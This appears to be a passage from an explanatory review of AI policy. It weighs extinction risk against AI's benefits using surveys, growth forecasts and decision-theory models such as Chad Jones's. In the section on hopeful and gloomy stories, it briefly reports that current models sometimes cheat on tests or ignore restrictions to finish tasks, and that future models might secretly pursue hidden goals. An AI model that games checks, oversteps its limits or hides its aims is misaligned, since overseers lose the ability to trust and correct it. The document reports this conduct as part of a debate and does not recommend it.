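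"Nearly everyone" slightly overstates the agreement among the students, since only about two-thirds of them gave the expected ranking in the version without further information. The utopian version also included a sentence saying that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The reminder did not mention this, so that sentence may explain some of the rise from 50% to 77%. However, a separate survey of 183 Americans supports the main interpretation. Those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51).

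Whether extinction is uniquely bad depends on how good the future would otherwise be. If the death of each 1% of the population counts as a loss of 1, going from no deaths to 80% is a loss of 80. Going from 80% to 100% is a loss of another 20, plus the whole future that the survivors would have built. If that future is worth more than 60, the second loss is larger than the first, and extinction is uniquely bad.

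The weight a planner gives to very bad outcomes therefore depends partly on the weight she gives to very good ones. Suppose she values the remaining lives of everyone alive today at 10, and thinks survival brings a 5% chance of a great future worth 1,000 and a 95% chance of an ordinary one worth 20. The loss from extinction would then be 10 + 50 + 19, or 79. If she valued the great future at only 100 and changed nothing else, the loss would be 10 + 5 + 19, or 34, which is less than half as much.

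Bostrom puts preventing extinction above everything else because extinction would rule out a magnificent future. Anyone who dismisses that future as fantasy has to give up his reason, though they can still think that eight billion deaths would be worse than anything in history. The case for preventing catastrophes that people survive depends less on such a future, since centuries of tyranny or torture would be terrible even without it.

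Convincing people that extinction is uniquely bad may do little to change their priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American in one survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. When Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

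The researchers then tried to change those priorities by asking some participants to consider the death of everyone in a city of one million before considering extinction. This roughly halved the median probability at which people would make extinction the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave it no more priority over other issues than before. A 10-to-15-minute course on expected value did not change priorities either. These results suggest that a government cannot count on public support for large sacrifices just because voters agree that extinction would be uniquely bad, though they do not show that the public is wrong.

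### Where extra effort changes the result

Another argument for putting catastrophe first is that planners can make more difference to the risks than to the benefits. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) treats a risk as more serious, other things equal, if people's actions can greatly change its probability. Amodei reasons similarly that markets will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, so effort does more good against the risks. He calls this maximising leverage.

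*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. It rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

A planner's leverage depends on what would happen without the planner. Suppose a company will start selling a drug in 2034 that saves 100,000 lives a year. A grant that brings the date forward by six months saves 50,000 people. If no company would ever make the drug, the same grant could save 100,000 people every year. Amodei's argument rests on the assumption that most of AI's benefits, like the drug in the first case, would come anyway.

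Safety often has weaker commercial support. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) describes this problem in ordinary software. Companies have a direct incentive to add features but less reason to fix security bugs, which cost them nothing until an attacker exploits them, and even then the losses often fall on other people. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it does to everyone else.

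Yet markets also undersupply many benefits, including treatments for people who cannot pay and discoveries that rivals can copy freely. Markets also reward some safety, since customers avoid products that fail. Amodei himself reports that when job candidates tell other AI companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it.

Leverage is a good basis for comparing individual projects, but a poor reason to put all harm prevention ahead of all work that brings benefits. A malaria vaccine that no company will fund may deserve public money more than a safety feature that every business customer already demands. The leverage argument for putting risks first also suits some planners better than others. The head of an AI company has unusual influence over the risks and can rely on ordinary sales to deliver many of the benefits. A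 health ministry can do little to align AI models but can do a great deal to speed up clinical trials.

### Hopeful and gloomy stories

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody can make good predictions by weighing happy and gloomy tales "like marbles on a scale". They are answering the many people who hear plausible stories of AI curing cancer and of AI killing everyone, and conclude that the chance of disaster must be somewhere in the middle.

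Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. An inventive writer could fill a book with stories about how that happened, and another could fill one with stories in which it didn't, but the truth would not lie halfway between them. The prediction is far too specific to come true unless something powerful pushes the world towards it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly specific. They argue that researchers will probably succeed in building AI much smarter than people, that current methods give researchers very little control over what it will pursue, and that most of the things it could pursue leave no place for humans.

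They are right that the number of stories proves nothing. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives two further reasons to distrust the count in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* People can describe in detail only the routes to extinction that they can find without superhuman intelligence, and anyone who thinks of a convincing one has good reason to keep it secret. A shortage of detailed gloomy stories is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the same reasons make the danger harder to check.

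The comparison with purple whales depends on developers having little control over what they produce. Thousands of people are trying to produce AI that does what its users want, while nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. Barak does not think anyone has solved alignment, but he observes that current models' failures are usually connected to the task. A model may cheat on a test or ignore an obvious restriction to finish, but it does not generally pretend to work while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He accepts that more capable models might. If his description continues to hold, good outcomes are a much larger target than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, though their argument becomes much stronger if it does not.

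Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even someone who can say only "maybe it's fifty-fifty" has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. Their policy therefore depends less on their own pessimism. They still want people to understand the arguments, because a government that is frightened but does not understand them may choose measures that do not address the problem.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, reached a similar conclusion in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary ethics committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that nobody can predict the future and that AI researchers disagree about which scenarios are likely. He described some scenarios as "incredibly, fantastically good" and others as terrible, possibly including human extinction. He said public policy should invest in seeing "through this fog" and make sure that society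 avoids catastrophes such as the upending of democracies or the creation of "monsters" that turn against humans.

Those who put catastrophe first argue that very good scenarios do not cancel terrible ones, because a government has a duty to protect its citizens whatever else they might gain. People already expect this of governments in other fields. A regulator would not approve a nuclear reactor with a serious chance of meltdown, however cheap its electricity. But regulators do approve reactors with a very small chance of meltdown, so the duty cannot require reducing every risk to zero. Legislators still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to do that they need some idea of the odds and the benefits.

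### When caution is dangerous too

The precautionary principle in environmental law supports acting before the evidence is complete. Under its best-known statement, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is mild because "cost-effective" allows governments to consider what their precautions would cost. A stricter version forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until someone has shown that it is safe.

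The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version forbids every option, because doing nothing can be dangerous too. In the case of AI, launching superintelligence might kill everyone. But Bostrom points out that a world without it would still face engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies, which a well-aligned superintelligence could help to control. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require surveillance powerful enough to support a totalitarian government.

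Barak describes the same difficulty within AI policy. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies makes it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but it also helps a small group seize power. Wide access has the opposite effects. A planner trying to rule out every terrible case can find that each measure against one makes another more likely.

A planner can put catastrophe first without adopting the strict precautionary principle. She can choose the path with the lowest total risk of existential catastrophe, as Bostrom recommended in a 2003 paper, and some path always has the lowest risk. But she then has to estimate probabilities, which many people hoped the precautionary principle would let them avoid. She may also reach an unexpected answer, because under this rule she should build superintelligence if it would remove more existential risk than it created.

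Waiting also does irreversible harm. People who die before a cure arrives never benefit from it, so only humanity as a whole can make up for a delay. How much this matters depends mostly on whether planners count future generations. If they do, Bostrom's comparison of risk reduction with a ten-million-year delay still favours safety, but if they don't, his models of timing show that the deaths during a pause can outweigh the reduction in risk.

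A pause could also last forever. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but finds the water cold and keeps putting it off. Even if nobody is indecisive, each new generation of officials may be young and healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety research. He expects competition between countries and companies to prevent an endless pause in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over when the pause ends.

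People who put catastrophe first should also worry about a permanent ban on superintelligence. If a very good future requires superintelligence, such a ban would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died from it. It would still be easier to reverse than extinction, since a later government could repeal it.

The safest kind of pause in this respect is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom notes that such leads now last only a few months. Lifland thinks the world needs years, and therefore an international agreement. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing. A successful agreement would also need a way to end, and Bostrom warns that governments would find it hard to write precise safety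 standards for lifting a ban.

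## The case for planning around the middle of the range

Other writers think both extremes get too much attention and want planners to concentrate on futures in which AI changes work, medicine and government gradually over several decades. *From AI boom to economic bust* (Korea Times, 2026), a commentary from Oxford, describes a growing divide between "fantasists" who expect abundance and "doomsters" who expect extinction, and argues that the promised boom is an illusion. Some people favor planning for gradual change because they think new technology changes an economy slowly, and others because they think talk of extremes draws attention away from harm that AI does today.

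### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for the middle of the range in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that will spread as earlier tools did, and that people should not think of it as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

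Their argument divides that spread into stages. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each:

- Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as large language models.
- Innovation: companies turn the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- Early adoption: individuals start using the products, for instance to make simple apps.
- Adaptation: organisations, habits and laws change to make full use of the technology. His example is extreme personalisation.

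The stages between inventing a technology and benefiting from it move at different speeds. A laboratory can release a better model every few months. A hospital that wants to use it needs a product built for hospitals, evidence that the product is safe, retrained staff and a rule about who is liable for mistakes. Electricity also spread in stages. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Faster invention does not speed up the later stages much, so the whole process is limited by how fast institutions change.

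Narayanan applies this to good and bad effects alike. In Persuasion's July 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he calls mass unemployment and threats to humanity valid concerns but expects AI's large effects to take decades.

He and Kapoor have since qualified the argument in two ways. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their work, includes a May 2025 essay called "AGI is not a milestone", whose subtitle denied that any capability threshold would lead to sudden impacts. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. He defended the general view again in October on The Ezra Klein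 Show, in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

The other qualification concerns misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their confidence about misuse therefore rests instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences fast enough.

### The economists' version

Many economists also expect modest effects. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates that AI could affect about 20% of economic activity. He expects firms to find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of the total, and to save about 14% of the cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

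*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Anthropic used the same framework with data on how people use its model, Claude, so the difference comes from the inputs. If firms automated the full 20% and saved 30% of the cost, Acemoglu's method would give 6% over the decade, about nine times his figure. He took his cost savings from studies of early AI assistants, so his estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of much stronger systems.

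Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, guessed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in January 2025 that AI would add about half a percentage point to yearly growth. His guess depends less on what AI can do than on human bottlenecks. He argued that as intelligence becomes plentiful, slow regulators, cautious managers and people who dislike change hold back growth more.

The growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti have modeled such "weak links". A drug might need four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. If AI cut the laboratory work to nothing, development would still take eight years, making it only 1.5 times as fast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their paper output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

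AI insiders expect AI to have a far larger effect on economic growth than economists do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects predictions from both groups, including early ones by Goldman Sachs and by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Almost all the economists expect an effect below 3% a year, while some insiders predict as much as 30%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and Amodei has suggested 10–15%.

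Growth rates are hard to picture, so the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend thinking about how rich people would become. The table shows how large the economy would be after ten years under each forecast, compared with one that grows at a steady 2%. It assumes the full effect starts immediately.

| Forecaster | Yearly effect | Economy after ten years, compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
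| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | 0.7% larger |
| Cowen | +0.5 points | 5% larger |
| Anthropic, from Claude usage | +0.7 to 1.8 points | 7–19% larger |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | 16% larger |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | +2.8 points | 31% larger |
| Amodei | 10–15% total growth | 2.1 to 3.3 times as large |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% total growth | 11 times as large |

Even the outcomes in the middle rows would be remarkable. The Korea Times commentary argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, total output would rise by "only" 20%. Over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth, nearly doubling the present American rate. By comparison, the spread of broadband internet added about one point in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we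 won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). The paper also complains that most economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, while few examine what people would want the extra output for.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) offer the most useful version of the sceptical case because they accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but they think five conditions must all hold for it to arrive within 10 to 15 years. First, AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending on the automated goods instead of on things that stay scarce, such as human company. Third, someone has to buy the output and firms have to invest to produce it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Fifth, AI has to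 automate research so thoroughly that technology improves explosively. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% growth a more reasonable baseline and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Listing five conditions for an outcome can make it look less likely than it is. If each condition had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 8%. But the conditions are probably linked, because AI that could automate research would also be better at automating everything else. That would make the chance of all five higher than 8%.

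### Why the two sides stay apart

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by a sceptic of explosive growth, starts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%.

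The organisers then had participants share their arguments and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers, which should have required understanding its reasons. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% while the AI experts' stayed at 25%, so the groups ended further apart. In a later study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

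Asterisk attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides, which give reasonable people little reason to move from where they started. If an argument is twice as likely to come up when explosive growth is on its way as when it isn't, someone who starts out giving explosive growth a 5% chance should move to about 10%, and someone who starts at 25% should move to 40%. Evidence 100 times as likely when explosive growth is on its way would take them to 84% and 97%, and the dispute would be nearly over. Economic models of AI are much weaker evidence than that. Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and business as usual under others, and nobody can yet observe which assumptions are right.

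The starting beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that mostly has nothing to do with AI. An economist who has studied a century of steady American growth knows that electricity, cars and computers arrived without changing the trend much. Someone who looks further back sees that growth has sped up several times. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the side that took explosive growth seriously also pointed to double-digit growth in China and South Korea. Those countries were copying existing technology, so their growth shows that an economy can absorb change quickly, but not that new technology can be invented that fast.

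This diagnosis is persuasive about the tails but less so about the middle. Karger and colleagues found that the median forecast for US growth around 2030 was 2.5% in every group they asked, including employees of AI companies. *AI's phony war?* concludes that most of the divide disappears when both sides have to make forecasts, "except where it matters most". The insiders in Cunningham's collection may therefore be more bullish than is usual in their own industry.

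### How the position has fared

So far the economy has behaved roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that AI was having little effect on work. His evidence from May 2026, as Kapoor and Narayanan report it, was that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. In October, *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reported that only technology firms were benefiting.

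This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster who expects an explosion in the 2030s would also expect a fairly quiet 2026. Quiet years mainly refute predictions of upheaval by now.

Their predictions about capabilities have done worse. The original essay predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that both predictions are failing. The first has clearly failed, since AI has overtaken people at geopolitical forecasting. The second is harder to judge, because most persuasion is not meant to make people act against their own interests.

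The diffusion argument, that adoption will be slow even if invention is fast, still holds despite the mistake. But the mistake weakens any reassurance about recursive self-improvement, because that reassurance depends on judging what AI will soon be able to do. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. By November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence.

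Doubling the pace would fall far short of an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. The blogger Noah Smith, who published the piece, expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion.

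### Delay or removal

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's eventual effect to the industrial revolution, so by the usual definition they expect transformative AI. They dispute how fast it will come. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets them as expecting steady progress over a few decades towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. Moll and Imas likewise make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

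Weak links delay very good outcomes but don't rule them out. In the drug example, automating the laboratory made development 1.5 times as fast. If AI later cut the trials from eight years to two, development would be six times as fast as at the start. Most of the gain comes when the last obstacles are removed. As with a deliberate pause, how much the delay matters depends mostly on whether planners take future generations into account.

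Slow diffusion also limits very bad outcomes much less than very good ones, because attackers, unlike developers of new treatments, do not have to wait for institutions. If institutions do set the pace, many of the dangers could arrive in the next two decades, before most of the benefits, which is a reason to pay more attention to catastrophe in that period.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should build resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation works, to some extent, because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months. They are right that a single barrier is brittle. But resilience depends on institutions adapting, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect to happen slowly. Restrictions that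 delay a dangerous capability by even six months could give defenders time they need, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release might provide that time.

### Whether extremes distract from present harm

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the use of automated systems, objects to the attention that extreme outcomes receive. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but complain that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. They also reject expected-value calculations that count all future generations, because the totals would outweigh any violation of people's rights today.

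They add that superintelligence suits AI companies as a subject because they can fund research on it without changing the products they sell, while accountability for those products would burden them now. In tests around regional elections in Germany, for example, AlgorithmWatch found that language models' safeguards did not effectively recognise regional candidates. A regulator can verify a failure like that and order a company to fix it.

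The claim that one concern displaces the other is the weak point. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but this shows only that safety received money. If funding AI safety had not been an option, a funder worried about extinction might have paid for pandemic research rather than election monitoring. Their best argument connects the two concerns. Rights violations can weaken democracies, and weak democracies may fail to cooperate against existential threats. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have a reason to pay for accountability too.

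Their warning about false precision also applies to the middle position, because if nobody knows whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%, planners can't claim it is small enough to ignore.

### What a median leaves out

*AI is not normal technology* observes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome. A median has half of the probability on each side, so it stays the same whether the worst outcomes have a 1% chance or a 20% chance. If a town has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would cost $100 million, its median yearly loss is zero but its expected loss is $2 million. A flood wall that costs $1 million a year and always works is therefore worth building. Similarly, economists who forecast near-normal growth still give rapid AI progress a 14% chance.

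A planner could still spend most of her money on preparing for the middle of the range if she cannot affect the extremes, or if the same measures help in every case. On jobs, for example, Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that governments should start to act now whether AI destroys work, reshapes it or creates more. Better unemployment insurance would help in all three cases, but it would do nothing about an engineered pandemic.

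Narayanan himself does not always plan by the most likely outcome. In his July keynote, he warned against rushing to get rich before AI makes human skills worthless, because anyone who does so and is wrong will have wasted the best years in history for building those skills. He was considering what people lose if they bet on the wrong future. A government that plans only for gradual change has to consider what would be lost if a catastrophe happened instead, because that loss could be permanent.

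## How gains and losses are weighed in formal models

Two planners who agree on every outcome and probability can still choose opposite policies because they combine the numbers by different rules. They can also disagree about how much better off people would be if AI made them ten times as rich. Formal models make both disagreements precise. In one model, changing a single assumption lowers the highest extinction risk worth accepting for unlimited wealth from 93% to 7%.

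### Four rules for one choice

Suppose a government can accelerate, pace or halt AI development without knowing whether advanced AI will turn out very good, middling or catastrophic. The payoffs below are hypothetical. In the last column, AI turns out to be dangerous, so pacing development reduces the damage and halting it prevents the damage entirely.

| Policy | Good (25%) | Middle (65%) | Catastrophe (10%) |
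|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 20 | −100 |
| Pace | 70 | 15 | −40 |
| Halt | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A planner who maximises expected value chooses to accelerate, because the expected value of accelerating is 25 + 13 − 10 = 28, which is higher than for either alternative. When the payoffs measure how much people value each outcome, and not just money, economists call this rule expected utility and treat it as the standard rule for choice under risk.

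The other three rules ignore probabilities:

- Maximin: choose the policy with the best worst case.
- Minimax regret: for each outcome, work out how much worse each policy does than the best policy for that outcome. Then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- Hurwicz's rule: give one weight to a policy's best payoff and the remaining weight to its worst, then choose the highest total.

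| Rule | Accelerate | Pace | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 28 | 23.25 | 5.75 | Accelerate |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −100 | −40 | 0 | Halt |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 100 | 40 | 90 | Pace |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0 | 15 | 5 | Pace |

Halting has a large regret because a government that halts AI gets 10 in the good outcome instead of 100. Minimax regret counts that missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size, while maximin ignores it.

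Hurwicz's rule is the closest of the four to giving both extremes equal weight. If w is the weight on the best payoff, accelerating scores 200w − 100, pacing 110w − 40 and halting 10w. The planner halts if w is below 0.4, paces if it is between 0.4 and about 0.67, and accelerates above that. Equal weight on the extremes therefore favours pacing here, but only because pacing keeps 70% of the largest gain and risks 40% of the largest loss.

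Each of the three rules that don't use probabilities has an awkward consequence. A planner who uses maximin would halt AI even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. Hurwicz's rule leaves out the middle outcome, which is the most likely. The choice under minimax regret can change when someone adds a bad option. Suppose the government could also race recklessly, for payoffs of 200, 20 and −400. Racing does worse than accelerating on all four rules, but it raises the best payoff in the good outcome to 200. The largest regret is now 130 from pacing and 100 from accelerating, so the government switches from pacing to accelerating.

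Expected value avoids these problems but needs probabilities that the planner trusts. If the chance of catastrophe rises and the chance of the middle outcome falls by the same amount, pacing becomes the best policy once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 17%, and halting becomes the best above 45%. Pacing is also the best policy if the probabilities stay the same but the catastrophe payoffs are 1.8 times as bad. A planner who thinks the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 5% and 30% gets no clear answer from expected value, and she can reasonably look at regrets as well.

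### How much extinction risk wealth can justify

The payoffs in that table are already on a scale of value. To put economic growth on such a scale, a planner must decide how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, called curvature here. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total value has a ceiling. With a curvature of 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

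Chad Jones, the Stanford economist who modeled weak links with Tonetti, used this idea to weigh growth against the risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), he examines when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. In the working paper (Jones 2023), he estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

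In a simplified model, AI either makes everyone ten times as rich or kills everyone at once. Today's consumption is 1, a year of life today is worth 6, and being dead is worth 0. If p is the probability of extinction and u(10) is the value of a year of life at ten times today's consumption, launching AI is worthwhile when (1 − p) × u(10) is more than 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/u(10).

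| Curvature | Value of a year at consumption c | Value at ten times today's consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 8.30 | 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.90 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.495 | 7.6% |

With a curvature of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a 14% risk of extinction. With log utility, this value has no upper limit, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certainty. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a curvature above 1.

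Longer lives raise the highest acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. If AI also doubles everyone's lifespan, then with a curvature of 2, each year is worth 6.9 instead of 6 and people live twice as many years, so they get 13.8 for every 6 they would have had. The highest acceptable risk rises from 13% to 57%. Doubling lifespans with no extra wealth would already justify a risk of 50%, because people would be risking years of life to gain more years, and the added years are worth as much as the original ones.

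### Jones's own cut-offs

The simplified version leaves out several things that Jones includes. In his model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and people discount the future by about 1% a year on top of the chance of dying. AI raises growth to 10% a year or, in an extreme case he calls a singularity, makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk at which AI would still be worth using.

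| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of these cut-offs are lower than the simplified ones because people would get richer even without AI. For a singularity at a curvature of 2, ordinary growth halves the cut-off, from 14% to 7.1%. Discounting reduces the benefit of longer lives because most of the extra years come late, so halving the death rate raises the discounted value of the future by only a third. With log utility, the cut-off for fast growth is higher than the simplified 28% because growth continues long after people are ten times as rich.

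If the curvature is 2 or more, the economic boom that AI companies promise justifies very little extinction risk, and most of the case for accepting a substantial risk must rest on medical advances. That supports Amodei's and Bostrom's emphasis on curing disease and ageing. The case then also depends on a forecast of health improvements, which 10% growth would not guarantee.

In another of Jones's models, the answer can depend heavily on the size of the risk. AI raises growth to 10% a year for as long as society runs it, but each year carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. With log utility that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich if they survive, but the chance of extinction is one in three. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is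 only 5, and society should never start because a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% a year but utility has a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

In the model, people stop gambling on growth as they get richer because their lives become more valuable to them, so poor people should be more willing than rich people to take the gamble. A safety standard that suits California may therefore seem far too strict to someone in a country where AI-driven growth would end hunger. But extinction would kill people in both places, and the model provides no way to decide whose attitude should count.

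### Future generations and the choice to wait

Giving future generations more weight, through a lower discount rate, can lower or raise the maximum acceptable risk in Jones's model, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. For a singularity at a curvature of 2, the maximum falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no medical benefit, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the maximum rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

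The 91% partly reflects faster population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. Jones therefore gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. In that example, a utilitarian who does not discount the future would still accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

These high figures come from comparing a launch now with never launching. Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that someone who counts future generations equally should accept even a very long delay if it would make the launch safer. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and safety research, and says his cut-offs apply once nobody can lower the risk further.

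Other work has started to fill this gap. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a society that can choose how long to pause AI. In its corrected calculations, some pause is best in some cases. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) looks at how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's simplest timing model, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people instinctively reject this, and that a planner who agrees with them might accept less extinction risk.

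### What reducing the risk is worth

A government that expects companies to build advanced AI anyway can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value the US government places on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

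Jones then makes assumptions about how well spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal amount is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions and no weight on future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

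Spending 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with a value of $100,000 per person for removing the entire 1% risk. That value is equivalent to about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. The recommended spending is higher, yet it would remove only a third of the risk, which would be worth about $33,000 per person. The draft seems to count ten years of spending as only one year of reduced consumption.

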